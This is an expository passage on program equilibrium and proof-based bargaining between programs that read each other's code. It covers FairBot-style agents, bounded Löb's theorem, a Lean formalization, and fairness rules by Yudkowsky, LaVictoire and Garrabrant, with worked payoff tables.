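Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations could use similar reasoning. Suppose two institutions have inspected each other's policies, and each has a policy of cooperating once it is confident that the other will. They could sign a document predicting that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. The document would give each institution the confidence that its own policy requires, even though it would not be a contract and would add no way to enforce cooperation.

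### Finite proof budgets

FairBot's unlimited search is a mathematical idealisation, so Critch supplied a version of the argument for programs that eventually give up. In this version, □ₖP means that P has a proof of at most *k* characters, and P(*k*) is a statement that depends on the budget *k*, such as "two DupocBots with budget *k* cooperate". If *S* proves that □ₖP(*k*) → P(*k*) for every *k*, then a single proof in *S* establishes P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. Applying that proof to a particular *k* adds little more than the characters needed to write *k* down, so the resulting proof fits within the budget when *k* is large.

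To prove this, Critch goes through the same derivation while keeping track of its length:

- Joining two proofs produces one whose length is their combined length plus a constant.
- Writing down the number *k* takes about log *k* characters. In binary, for example, one million takes only 20 digits.
- Verifying a proof within *S* takes a longer proof. Critch expects the increase to be roughly proportional for realistic systems.

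The sentence Ψ also gets its own budget and becomes "If this sentence has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then P(*k*)", where *g*(*k*) grows faster than log *k* but much more slowly than *k*. The extra characters can exceed a small budget, but *k* eventually outgrows them, so the whole argument fits when *k* is above the threshold.

Two DupocBots therefore cooperate whenever their budgets are large enough. The theorem doesn't give the required size, and if the budgets are too small for either program to complete a proof, both defect. Whether a program is provably compliant thus depends on the searcher's budget as well as on how the program would behave.

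Critch also extended the result to programs that differ from each other. Each program must cooperate if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and the length of proof it will consider must grow sufficiently with the length of the other program's code. Any two such programs cooperate once both of their budgets pass a certain point, even if the budgets aren't equal.

The argument also works when programs act with some randomness. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other program cooperates with probability at least *q*. If *q* is 0.9, two such programs with large budgets both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

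Speed is a bigger obstacle. Checking strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so searching for proofs of even a few hundred characters would be infeasible. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But the details of that proof depend on how the owners have written their programs, so there is a trade-off between speed and flexibility. Barasz and colleagues declined to conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-off dilemmas, because the computations may be intractable and the result assumes that agents can exchange source code with perfect reliability.

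### What a proof guarantees and what a failed search does not

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate, so if its proof system is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. This makes DupocBot what is usually called unexploitable. Unlike the result about mutual cooperation, this holds for every budget, however small.

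It also explains why two DupocBots with large budgets form a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) separates this claim into two parts, that the programs cooperate and that neither owner gains by switching programs. Löb's theorem establishes the first. The second holds because Bob could get more than 2 only by defecting while Alice's program cooperates, which soundness rules out. If he submits a program that defects, hers also defects and he gets 1.

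An unsuccessful search has no comparable guarantee. If DupocBot finds no proof that Bob's program cooperates, that doesn't prove the program defects. The program might cooperate for reasons that take too long to prove, perhaps because its code is convoluted, and DupocBot will then defect against it anyway. Critch and colleagues see some benefit in this, since it rewards opponents for being easy to verify.

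Proving that a search has failed can also be difficult. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof that it will defect against a copy of itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. A sound system can't contain such a proof within the program's budget, because the program would find it and cooperate, making the proven statement false. The search therefore fails and the program defects, but no proof within the budget shows that it will. Proving that a search failed can thus take more characters than the search allowed.

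FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to improve on this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

FairBot should pass PrudentBot's test because it defects against DefectBot. But it defects only because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot must prove that no such proof exists. Since DefectBot provably defects, a proof that it cooperates would make the proof system inconsistent. PrudentBot must therefore prove that the system is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem can't be done within the system itself. Barasz and colleagues solve this by having PrudentBot use a stronger system for the test,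 Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot is then unexploitable and cooperates with both FairBot and copies of itself.

With a finite budget, a stronger system is no longer such a simple solution. The original system can prove that any particular search of limited length fails, since this is a finite check, but the proof may not fit within PrudentBot's budget. Whether it fits is tied to the open question in logic of how many symbols a system needs to prove that it contains no contradiction shorter than *n* symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that two PrudentBots with equal, large budgets both cooperate if the necessary proofs are short enough and both defect otherwise.

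### When neither search succeeds

Critch and colleagues also describe a program with the opposite default. CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", defects if it finds a proof that the other program will defect against it, and otherwise cooperates. Because its proof system is sound, CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it, but other programs can exploit it. With a budget of ten characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because a proof that DefectBot defects doesn't fit in that budget, while with a budget of a billion characters it finds the proof and defects.

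Two CupodBots with large budgets both defect, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot. If there is a proof that both will defect, each finds it and defects, so Löb's theorem applies as before, with mutual defection in place of mutual cooperation. They get 1 each, whereas two CupodBots whose budgets are too small to prove anything would both cooperate and get 2 each.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, which suggests that the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it can't be the one that cooperates. This argument is flawed because the swap changes the programs but not the proof system. If the system represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a proof about one action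 might be slightly shorter than the matching proof about the other. One program's search could then succeed while the other's failed.

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by specifying a proof system that treats the actions symmetrically. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. They measure the length of a proof by counting its symbols, all weighted equally. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore produces another valid proof of the same length. The swap must also turn a statement about DupocBot into a statement about CupodBot, so Duclaux and colleagues construct program names that change accordingly.

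DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Each statement turns into the other under the swap, so if the programs have equal budgets, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

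The result holds for every budget, so CupodBot can't avoid this outcome by searching for longer if DupocBot's budget grows as well. Both programs were looking for proofs of true statements, since CupodBot does cooperate and DupocBot does defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved the result only for their own proof system, and the symmetry argument wouldn't apply to a system in which proofs about the two actions differ in length.

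The two programs search equally hard and neither finds a proof, so their payoffs differ only because of what they do by default. A program that trusts by default can lose to one that doesn't. In the division of the 100 units, Alice's program protects her by default, because it takes no less than half when it can't prove that Bob would accept less. If Bob's program instead gives in unless it can prove that Alice would settle for half, he loses out whenever his search fails.

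A protective default can also leave both sides worse off. Two DupocBots with small proof budgets defect and get 1 each, although both would have cooperated if they could have proved more. The loss is larger when Alice and Bob bargain, because if both searches fail, they could be left with incompatible demands and get −50 each.

### Checking the results by machine

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, as the guesses about DupocBot show. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their theory in Lean 4, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Their formalization is the first for programs with limited proof budgets. It has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took around two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, but this doesn't affect whether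 the proofs are valid, because the kernel checks them all. People still have to check that the definitions capture the intended ideas, but the results depend on only ten definitions.

More than half of the code establishes one ingredient of the bounded version of Löb's theorem, a limit on the work a system needs to verify a proof within itself. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work is proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, in which the work grows no faster than the sixteenth power of the length. This bound is enough because the argument requires verifying only proofs that are extremely short compared with the budget. But the theorem may guarantee cooperation only for enormous budgets, since even the sixteenth power of log₂ *k* stays above *k* until *k* has 33 digits. Far smaller budgets may actually suffice.

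The formalization covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program's pairing with itself. It settles 69 of them for large budgets. The other nine depend on whether a proof that some search failed can fit within the budget. In one of these, DupocBot faces a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. This program cooperates with DupocBot, but only because it searches for a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot and finds none. Nobody knows whether DupocBot can prove within its budget that the program will cooperate, and so cooperate in return.

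Critch and colleagues described a program meant to pre-empt exploitation, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". Duclaux and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget, this program defects against every program, including CooperateBot. Their result corrects a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who had given it as an easy exercise to show that the program cooperates with CooperateBot.

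The trouble is that formal logic counts "if X, then Y" as true whenever X is false. If the program finds a proof of its condition, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the whole condition true, no matter what the other program does. Finding a proof of the condition therefore makes it true, and Löb's theorem guarantees that the program will find one.

The cooperative counterpart, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate", doesn't have this problem. Finding the proof makes it cooperate, so the condition is true only if the other program does too. Critch and colleagues show that this program is unexploitable, and that with a large budget it cooperates with both DupocBot and copies of itself. A bargaining program could have the same problem as the defecting version. If Alice's program fights whenever it can prove "if I give way, Bob will take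 everything", it may fight Bob even if he would have been content with half.

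## How can agents that disagree about fairness reach a deal by proof?

Two versions of FairBot each have to prove only that the other cooperates. When Alice and Bob divide 100 units, many divisions are better for both than a fight, so their programs also have to settle on the same division.

Patrick LaVictoire, one of FairBot's designers, adapted proof-based programs to this problem. Barasz and colleagues had named FairBot and its relatives "modal agents", after the modal logic of provability, and the new programs became modal bargaining agents. Such a program takes its part in a deal if it can prove that the other program will take the matching part, and otherwise it takes a default action. For example, Alice's program could demand 60 if it proves that Bob's will demand 40, and fight otherwise. If Bob's program demands 40 once it proves that Alice's will demand 60, Löb's theorem applies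 as before. Both programs find their proofs and the agents divide the units 60–40. (Alice's share comes first throughout.)

This works only if both programs look for the same deal. Suppose Bob's program demands 60 and looks for a proof that Alice's will demand 40. Then neither program finds its proof, and the agents fight.

Alice could give her program a list of deals to try in order: 60–40, then 50–50, then 40–60. But Bob can read the list and pick the deal he likes best. If he submits a program that accepts only 40–60, her first two searches fail, the third succeeds, and he gets 60. Alice needs a way to reach a deal when Bob sincerely disagrees about what is fair, without rewarding him for pretending to disagree.

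### Limiting what the other side gets

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed such a rule after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Each agent starts from a fair point, the efficient outcome it considers fair. In the simplest version of the rule, the agent accepts any outcome that gives the other side no more than that point would, even if the outcome is unfair to the agent itself.

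Say Alice considers 60–40 fair and Bob considers 40–60 fair. Alice accepts any outcome in which Bob gets at most 40, and Bob accepts any outcome in which Alice gets at most 40. The best outcome acceptable to both gives 40 to each. They leave 20 units unclaimed, but each is 90 units better off than after a fight.

Under this rule, Bob's fair point limits Alice's share but doesn't affect his own. If he claims that 80 is his fair share, he cuts Alice's payoff to 20 and still gets 40, so exaggerating gains him nothing. A compromise halfway between the two fair points would instead give 50–50 if Bob claimed 60 and 40–60 if he claimed 80, so he would gain 10 units by exaggerating.

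The unclaimed units remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose Alice and Bob always divided the leftovers evenly afterwards. With claims of 60 each, they would end at 50–50. If Bob claimed 80, Alice would have 20 and Bob 40, and an even division of the remaining 40 units would bring them to 40–60. This matches the halfway compromise, so Bob would again gain by exaggerating. The rule therefore works only if the agents can commit to leaving some units unclaimed.

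Yudkowsky illustrates this with a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation gives each player 12 and full defection gives each 8. A player who considers 12–12 fair should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and its opponent 14, even though 9 is more than 8, because otherwise anyone who could read its code would offer only that deal. The player can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for its opponent, because the opponent then does worse than it would have by agreeing to 12–12, even if it sincerely believes it deserved more than 12.

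The rule takes the fair point as given. Yudkowsky imagined a "magical" solution that supplies one, partly because different agents' payoffs have no common unit. The Nash bargaining solution is one candidate because it doesn't depend on the units, but agents may prefer other formulas. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs go to war because they define bullying by different formulas. The rule could prevent such a war. If both AIs followed it, they would still reach a deal but would lose part of the gains because their formulas differ.

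Alice could also discourage exaggeration by accepting an unfair deal only some of the time. In the discussion of *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, one reader suggested choosing the probability so that the other side expects no more than its fair share. Suppose Alice considers 50–50 fair, Bob insists on 60, and a fight leaves each of them with −50. If Alice accepts with probability 10/11, Bob expects 60 × 10/11 − 50 × 1/11 = 50, and Alice expects about 32. Yudkowsky's rule would give Alice 40 and Bob 50. The random version is worse for Alice because it sometimes ends in a fight, but it works even if the agents cannot leave units unclaimed.

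The same reader proposed giving the leftovers to a third agent, Charlie, who would give Alice and Bob the leftovers from his own disputes. Nothing would go to waste, and neither Alice nor Bob would benefit from disagreeing. The scheme fails if Charlie can secretly return some of the units to one of them, or if everyone is a party to the deal, leaving no outsider.

### Why add a small penalty?

Stuart Armstrong, another participant in the discussion, proposed the simplest version of the rule. It wastes the least but gives Bob no reason to moderate his claim. He gets 40 whether he claims 60 or 80, while Alice gets 40 if he claims 60 and 20 if he claims 80. If he is slightly spiteful, or breaks ties at her expense, he will claim 80. He could also threaten to raise his claim unless she lowers hers, since carrying out the threat wouldn't reduce his own share.

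Yudkowsky preferred a slight slope, so that the other side does a little worse the further the outcome is from the agent's fair point. In one of his sequences of acceptable outcomes, the payoffs fall from 100–100 to 98–99 and then to 96–98. The agent loses two units at each step and the other side loses one.

Suppose Alice and Bob each apply a penalty of 0.1. For every unit Alice's share falls below the 60 she considers fair, she lowers Bob's limit by 0.1 units. She accepts an outcome only if *b* ≤ 40 − 0.1(60 − *a*), where *a* is her share and *b* is Bob's. Bob uses a similar formula based on his own fair point. The table shows what happens as Bob's fair point changes while Alice's stays at 60–40.

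| Share Bob considers fair for himself | Result without a penalty | Result with a penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 50 | 50, 40 | 48.9, 38.9 |
| 60 | 40, 40 | 37.8, 37.8 |
| 80 | 20, 40 | 15.6, 35.6 |

With the penalty, Bob loses a little more each time he raises his claim. The disadvantage is that the agents also lose more when they honestly disagree. The graduated penalties proposed for superintelligences in a commitment race follow the same formula with a penalty of 0.5, which is why two claims of 51% left each side with 47%.

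A penalty also matters when some agents are easy to exploit. Suppose most of the agents that Alice may meet consider 50–50 fair, but a few would settle for 30. Without a penalty, she can claim 70 at no risk, because she still gets 50 from most agents and gets 70 from the few. But everyone else can reason the same way, and when two agents who claim 70 meet, each gets only 30. If everyone applies a penalty of 0.1, Alice gets only about 47.8 from an ordinary agent when she claims 70. Claiming 70 then benefits her only if more than one agent in ten would settle for 30. The penalty has to be steeper if exploitable agents are more common.

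The other side's alternatives also matter. Yudkowsky gives the example of a seller who responds to an unfair price by selling the buyer only half as many paperclips. This doesn't punish the buyer if he can get the other half next door on the same terms. Bob must end up worse off even after using his other opportunities.

### Turning the rule into a proof search

The rule determines which deals an agent accepts, but two programs still have to find the same one. LaVictoire's algorithm, which uses a suggestion by another of FairBot's designers, Benja Fallenstein, does this in four steps:

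1. Both programs start with the same finite list of possible deals in the same order.
2. Each program crosses out the deals that give the other side more than its own fair point allows.
3. At the *N*th deal, unless it has crossed that deal out, the program searches for a proof that the other program will choose the same deal. If it finds one, it chooses the deal and stops.
4. If it reaches the end of the list, it takes the default action.

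In a small example game, Alice and Bob each get 0 if they fail to agree. They can agree on an outcome that pays Alice 2 and Bob 3, written (2,3), or on one that pays (3,2). They can also use a shared random device to mix any of these three outcomes, so the possible payoffs form a triangle, the convex hull of (0,0), (2,3) and (3,2). Alice considers (3,2) fair and Bob considers (2,3) fair.

To get a finite list, the programs draw grid lines at the payoffs of the unmixed efficient outcomes, which are 2 and 3 for each agent. Apart from the default, the lines cross inside the triangle at (3,2), (2,3) and (2,2). The level of a point is the number of grid lines between it and the default, counted along both axes. The points (3,2) and (2,3) have level 3, and (2,2) has level 2. The programs list the points from the highest level down, with ties in any order that both programs share.

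Suppose the first deal is (3,2). Bob's program has ruled it out because it gives Alice more than 2, so Alice's search for a proof fails. Alice's program has ruled out the second deal, (2,3), so Bob's search fails too. Both programs accept (2,2), so by Löb's theorem both searches succeed for that deal and each agent gets 2.

The agents could have averaged 2.5 each by tossing a coin between (2,3) and (3,2), so the disagreement leaves each with a fifth less than an even compromise. But 2 is the least either could get in any efficient outcome. Without a penalty, the rule never gives an agent less than its worst efficient payoff, because the other side's fair point is itself efficient. The rule therefore reaches at least the payoff pair that *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls the Pareto meet minimum.

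The method extends to more than two agents. Each agent accepts only deals that give the others no more than its own fair point would, so each ends up with the smallest share that any other agent considers fair for it. For example, if three agents divide 90 units and each thinks it deserves 40 and the others deserve 25 each, every agent gets 25 and 15 units go unclaimed.

### Why the proof systems have to match

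Step 3 is harder than it looks because Bob's program reaches the third deal only if its earlier searches have failed. A proof that it will choose the third deal must also show that those searches fail. PrudentBot has the same problem, since a consistent system can't prove that an unlimited search for proofs in that system fails.

The solution is again to use stronger systems. PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic (PA) with an added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds an axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. The programs search for the first deal in PA+1, the second in PA+2 and the *N*th in PA+*N*. At each deal, they can then prove that the searches in the weaker systems failed.

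Both programs have to search for the same deal in the same proof system. Suppose Bob's list has one extra deal at the front, which moves everything else down a place. He now searches for (2,3) in PA+3 and for (2,2) in PA+4, while Alice still searches for (2,2) in PA+3. To prove that Bob will choose (2,2), she must prove that his search for (2,3) fails. She can't do this in PA+3, because PA+3 can't prove that any search in PA+3 fails. Alice's search for (2,2) therefore finds nothing, and her program takes the default action. Bob's search for (2,2) also fails, because Alice's program won't choose that deal. Both agents get 0, even though they both accept (2,2) and have it on their lists.

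The programs also have to name the whole deal. If each named only its own payoff, Alice's choice of 2 could be her part of either (2,2) or (2,3). Bob's program would then choose 3 if it found a proof that she will choose 2. Alice's program is looking for a proof that he will choose 2, so its search would fail and they would not reach a deal.

Like FairBot's search, these searches are unlimited. Critch made such searches finite for mutual cooperation, but a bargaining program with a finite budget would, like PrudentBot, also need short proofs that the other program's earlier searches fail. The algorithm therefore shows that a deal is logically possible, but not how much computation an actual agent would need.

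### When both sides are generous

The shared order matters little when each agent's idea of fairness favours itself, because the first deal on the list that both accept is then also the best one that both accept. The order matters much more when the agents are generous. If Alice thinks Bob deserves 60 and Bob thinks Alice deserves 60, both accept every division from 40–60 to 60–40. They settle on whichever of these comes first, so each agent wants its own favourite listed first, and they may fail to agree on a list.

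One suggestion was to accept only deals in which *neither* side gets more than it would at the agent's fair point. This leaves nothing to argue over, but it wastes whatever the agents were willing to give each other. In the running example, each would get 40, although both would have accepted 50–50. In the extreme case, two people who each offer the other a whole dollar would have to burn it.

A variant from the discussion of LaVictoire's algorithm handles generosity better and needs no grid. Each program outputs only the payoff it will take, and both agents get 0 if the pair of payoffs isn't possible. The agents share a decreasing list of "areas" instead of a list of deals. The area of an outcome is the product of the two agents' gains over the default, which the Nash bargaining solution maximises. Each agent privately chooses a fairness curve, which starts at its fair point and gives the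 division it would accept at each smaller area.

The search has two phases. In the speculative phase, a program tries to get more than its fair share in case the other side is generous. If the list has *m* areas, the program first asks for *m* times its fair share, then *m*/2 times, then *m*/3 times, and so on down to the fair share itself. At each step, it needs a proof that the other program will take a compatible payoff that isn't more than the other side's fair share. If this phase produces no deal, the program enters the bargaining phase and moves down the fairness curve one area at a time, using a stronger proof system at each new step.

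In the triangle example, the areas can be 6, 4 and 0, so *m* is 3. Alice's fairness curve passes through (3,2), (2,2) and (0,0).

- In PA+1 and PA+2, her program considers asking for 9 and then 4.5. Both are impossible.
- In PA+3, it asks for 3, which would require Bob to take 2. Bob's program is asking for 3 as well, so there is no proof to find.
- In PA+4, the bargaining phase starts with the same request, which fails again.
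- In PA+5, both programs ask for 2. Each can now prove that the other will take 2, and they settle at (2,2).

As the lists of areas get finer, two agents whose ideas of fairness favour themselves settle closer to the point where their curves cross. Generous agents scale up their requests together. For example, if the default is 0 and each agent thinks it deserves only 4 of 10 units, both end up with about 5. Rescaling either agent's payoffs doesn't change the outcome.

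### Fair sets and fixed points

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant 2017) generalizes Yudkowsky's rule by replacing the fair point with a fair set, which contains every outcome in which a player doesn't consider itself exploited, even if it exploits others. The procedure takes the outcomes in every player's fair set and picks one that is Pareto-efficient *among those*. The essay is part of a series that Garrabrant developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon.

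This would be useless if the fair sets had nothing in common. Garrabrant therefore restricts which sets a player may choose. Let *r* be an outcome, which specifies how likely each player is to take each of its actions. Player *i* must have a rule *f*ᵢ that takes *r* and returns the responses that player *i* would consider non-exploited. The fair set consists of the outcomes in which the player's own behaviour is one of these responses. The rule has to meet three conditions:

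- It always returns at least one response. Whatever the others do, a player can do *something* that protects it from exploitation.
- If it allows two responses, it also allows any random mixture of them.
- It has no sudden gaps. If a sequence of outcomes and allowed responses approaches a limit, the rule allows the limiting response too.

Under these conditions, a mutually fair outcome always exists. The proof combines the players' rules into one that takes an outcome and returns every combination of allowed responses. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some outcome, called a fixed point, is among the combinations this rule returns for it. (In the simplest case, a continuous curve that runs from the left side of a square to the right must cross the diagonal.) At the fixed point, each player's behaviour is a response its own rule allows, so the outcome is in every player's fair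 set.

At least one mutually fair outcome is also efficient within the set of mutually fair outcomes. The set is closed and bounded, so some outcomes in it give player 1 the highest payoff the set allows. Among these, some are best for player 2, and so on. Any outcome that remains after the last player is efficient within the set. This shows only that an efficient choice exists, and the procedure doesn't have to favour player 1 in this way.

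Garrabrant applies the method to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*. Their payoffs are 2*q* − *p* and 2*p* − *q*, so each player gets 1 under full cooperation and 0 under full defection. If each player feels exploited whenever the other gets more, the only mutually fair outcomes have *p* = *q*, and the best of these is full cooperation.

In his next example, each player thinks it should have to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. That would give the first player 1.1 and the second 0.8. Neither will let the other get more than 0.8, and each also applies a penalty of 0.1, as in Yudkowsky's sloped rule. The first player's condition is:

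0.8 − *U*₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − *U*₁)

Here *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the two payoffs. Substituting their formulas gives *p* ≤ (40*q* + 23)/70, and the second player's condition is the same with *p* and *q* exchanged. The best outcome that satisfies both conditions has *p* = *q* = 23/30. Each player cooperates about 77% of the time and gets about 0.77. Without the penalty, each would get 0.8.

Each player wants only a 10% exemption from cooperating, but together they lose 23% of what full cooperation would give them. Most of this loss comes from the disagreement, and the penalty adds about 3 percentage points. Either player could get 0.8 by agreeing to the other's terms, so neither gains from its own claim.

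Mutual fairness and efficiency don't always determine a single outcome. Suppose the second player always cooperates and considers any outcome fair if it cooperates. The first player objects only to getting less than the other. Every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is then mutually fair and efficient, and the payoffs range from (2,−1) to (1,1). Garrabrant's procedure picks one arbitrarily, so it doesn't protect a player who demands very little.

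Garrabrant also considers a bystander, a third player who has no actions but wants the other two to do as badly as possible. Any change that helps the first two players hurts the bystander, so every outcome counts as efficient, even full defection. The series refines the definition to fix this problem. In the version with programs, the two players' programs refer to each other but not to the bystander, so Garrabrant can leave the bystander's preferences out of the choice.

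These programs consult a reflective oracle instead of searching for proofs. The oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Several consistent sets of answers may exist, and a "cooperative" oracle chooses among them using roughly the efficiency test above. A later essay, *Distributed Cooperation*, describes a procedure for finding the kind of efficient equilibrium such an oracle would produce. Using an oracle avoids the problem of matching proof systems, but both players have to rely on the same oracle.

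### What the two sides have to settle beforehand

All of these schemes assume that the agents know which outcomes are possible, what each outcome is worth to both of them and what happens by default. Most also need shared randomness so that the agents can randomize between outcomes. The schemes differ in what else the agents must share before they start.

| Scheme | What both sides must share | What each side chooses alone |
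|---|---|---|
| List of deals | The deals, their order and the proof system for each | Its fair point |
| List of areas | The areas, or just the largest area and the number of equal steps | Its fairness curve |
| Fair sets | An oracle and a way to choose among efficient, mutually fair outcomes | Its fair set |

LaVictoire accepted that agents might independently arrive at a natural order for the deals or a natural list of areas, much as people can pick the same meeting place without discussing it. He was more reluctant to require agents to exchange their complete ideas of fairness first. That would make the problem easy, because each program could calculate the best outcome that everyone considers fair and demand its share if it can prove that the result will be fair. But it would require more communication than the agents' environment allows. The area method avoids the exchange for two agents,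 and for larger groups if each agent's idea of fairness is a separate curve for each of the others. More complicated ideas of fairness may still require it.

Agents without a shared list could negotiate over the list first. Each would draw an order at random from those it considers natural and try to prove that the other will use it. They would repeat this with a stronger proof system each time. If both agents consider some of the same orders natural, the chance that they still haven't matched shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, though slowly.

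LaVictoire later suggested drawing deals at random. Each program would draw only from the deals it accepts, strongly favouring those that give it high utility. The first deal that both draw on the same turn would probably be close to the best one they both accept. Neither program needs the other's list of acceptable deals, but they may need a very large number of turns, and both must still assign the same proof system to the *N*th turn.

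## How does a proof-based demand fare against rigid, fair and conceding programs?

Alice's own program needs much less preparation than LaVictoire's schemes. It considers only two demands, all 100 units or half of them, so she and Bob don't have to agree on a list of deals. To see how well it does, suppose that each of them submits one of four programs:

- Hard demands 100, whatever the other program is.
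- Fair demands 50, whatever the other program is.
- Conceder works out what the other program will demand and takes what is left.
- Prover is Alice's program. It demands 100 if it can prove that the other program would accept this, and otherwise demands 50.

Assume for now that Prover has a large enough budget to find any proof it needs. Each cell of the table shows what the program in that row gets against the program in that column.

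| | Hard | Fair | Conceder | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | −50 | −50 | 100 | −50 |
| **Fair** | −50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Conceder** | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Prover** | −50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The table gives two Conceders an even split of 50 each by convention, because each would have to work out the other's demand first and neither would ever finish. Two Provers reach an even split without this convention. Prover demands at least 50 in both of its branches, so a sound proof system contains no proof that it would accept nothing. Neither Prover can find such a proof about the other, so both demand 50.

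Prover does at least as well as Hard and Fair in every column. It avoids Hard's fights with Fair and Prover, and it gets 50 more than Fair does from Conceder. Conceder does better than Prover only against Hard, where it gets 0 instead of −50. It gets 50 less than Prover does against Conceder and against Prover, and the same against Fair. Alice should therefore choose Prover over Conceder if she thinks Bob is more likely to submit Conceder or Prover than Hard. If all four are equally likely, Prover averages 37.5, Fair and Conceder average 25 each, and Hard averages −12.5.

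This ranking depends on which programs are in the table. Barasz and colleagues point out that no program can do best against every opponent, because someone could always write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. For example, Bob could demand 50 from Fair but fight any program whose code contains a demand for 100. Fair would then get 50, and Prover would get −50. Barasz and colleagues don't expect programs that punish arbitrary features of other programs to arise naturally. But Bob might submit this one to discourage exploitation, so the feature it punishes isn't arbitrary.

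### The price of being provably willing to yield

If Bob submits Conceder, he gets 50 from Fair but nothing from Prover, because Conceder is provably compliant. Prover would have settled for half, so Bob can gain 50 units against it by switching to Fair.

Bob has no such remedy against Hard. Hard and Conceder are an equilibrium, because any other program in the table would leave him with −50. Prover and Conceder also divide the units 100–0, but they aren't an equilibrium. Unlike a rigid demand, one that depends on Bob's willingness to yield gives him a reason to stop being willing.

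Bob could also stay willing to concede but hide it, by rewriting Conceder in code so convoluted that the proof of his compliance no longer fits in Alice's budget. Prover then demands 50 and Bob takes the other 50. Against Hard he still gives way and gets 0. This hidden Conceder does as well as Fair against Fair, Conceder and Prover, and 50 units better against Hard. The disguise works only until Alice can run a longer search.

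Alice may not need a proof if Bob's behaviour reveals his intentions. DiGiovanni considers a server where Bob can look up Alice's program before committing to his own. If he looks, he probably means to adapt his program to hers, so she has an incentive to make her program demand more if he has looked. Bob may then prefer to commit without looking, even though this raises the risk of a fight.

### Exploiting compliance or rewarding fairness

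Alice could instead use a program, Rewarder, that demands 50 if it can prove that Bob's program will take 50, and demands 100 otherwise.

Rewarder splits evenly with Fair because Fair's demand is easy to prove. It also splits evenly with Conceder. If there were a proof that Conceder will take 50, Rewarder would demand 50 and Conceder would take the remaining 50, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Two Rewarders reach an even split the same way two FairBots do.

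| Bob's program | What Bob gets from Prover | What Bob gets from Rewarder |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | −50 | −50 |
| Fair | 50 | 50 |
| Conceder | 0 | 50 |
| Hidden Conceder | 50 | 0 |

As the last two rows show, Bob benefits from making his code hard to analyse when he faces Prover, but easy to analyse when he faces Rewarder, because Rewarder gives him his half only if the search succeeds. An incentive to write code that is easy to analyse is an advantage for agents that hope to avoid conflict by reading each other's programs.

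However, Rewarder also makes it safer to concede, which helps Hard. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice will submit Hard. If she would otherwise submit Prover, Fair earns him 30 on average and Conceder earns him nothing. If she would otherwise submit Rewarder, Fair still earns him 30 on average, but Conceder earns him 40. He would then concede, and Hard's demand for everything would succeed. Prover gives Bob a better incentive to resist Hard, but resisting leads to a fight whenever Alice does submit Hard. Rewarder's incentives look better when rigid demands are rare.

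Rewarder can also fail against Prover, even though both can take 50. Prover takes 50 only because its search for a proof fails, and Rewarder has to prove that the search fails, as PrudentBot did. If Rewarder can't prove this, it demands 100 and the two programs fight.

Alice gives up 50 units whenever she spares a Conceder, so it matters whether her restraint influences anyone. Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of unconditional cooperators with a deliberately silly example, in which someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could have mutated and put its host in hospital, but it "cooperated" by staying mild. Nobody feels obliged to return the favour by spreading it. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, they add, one might negotiate with it. Similarly, Alice gains nothing by sparing a Bob whose program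 would be the same whatever she did, but her restraint may be worthwhile if Bob chooses his program with hers in mind.

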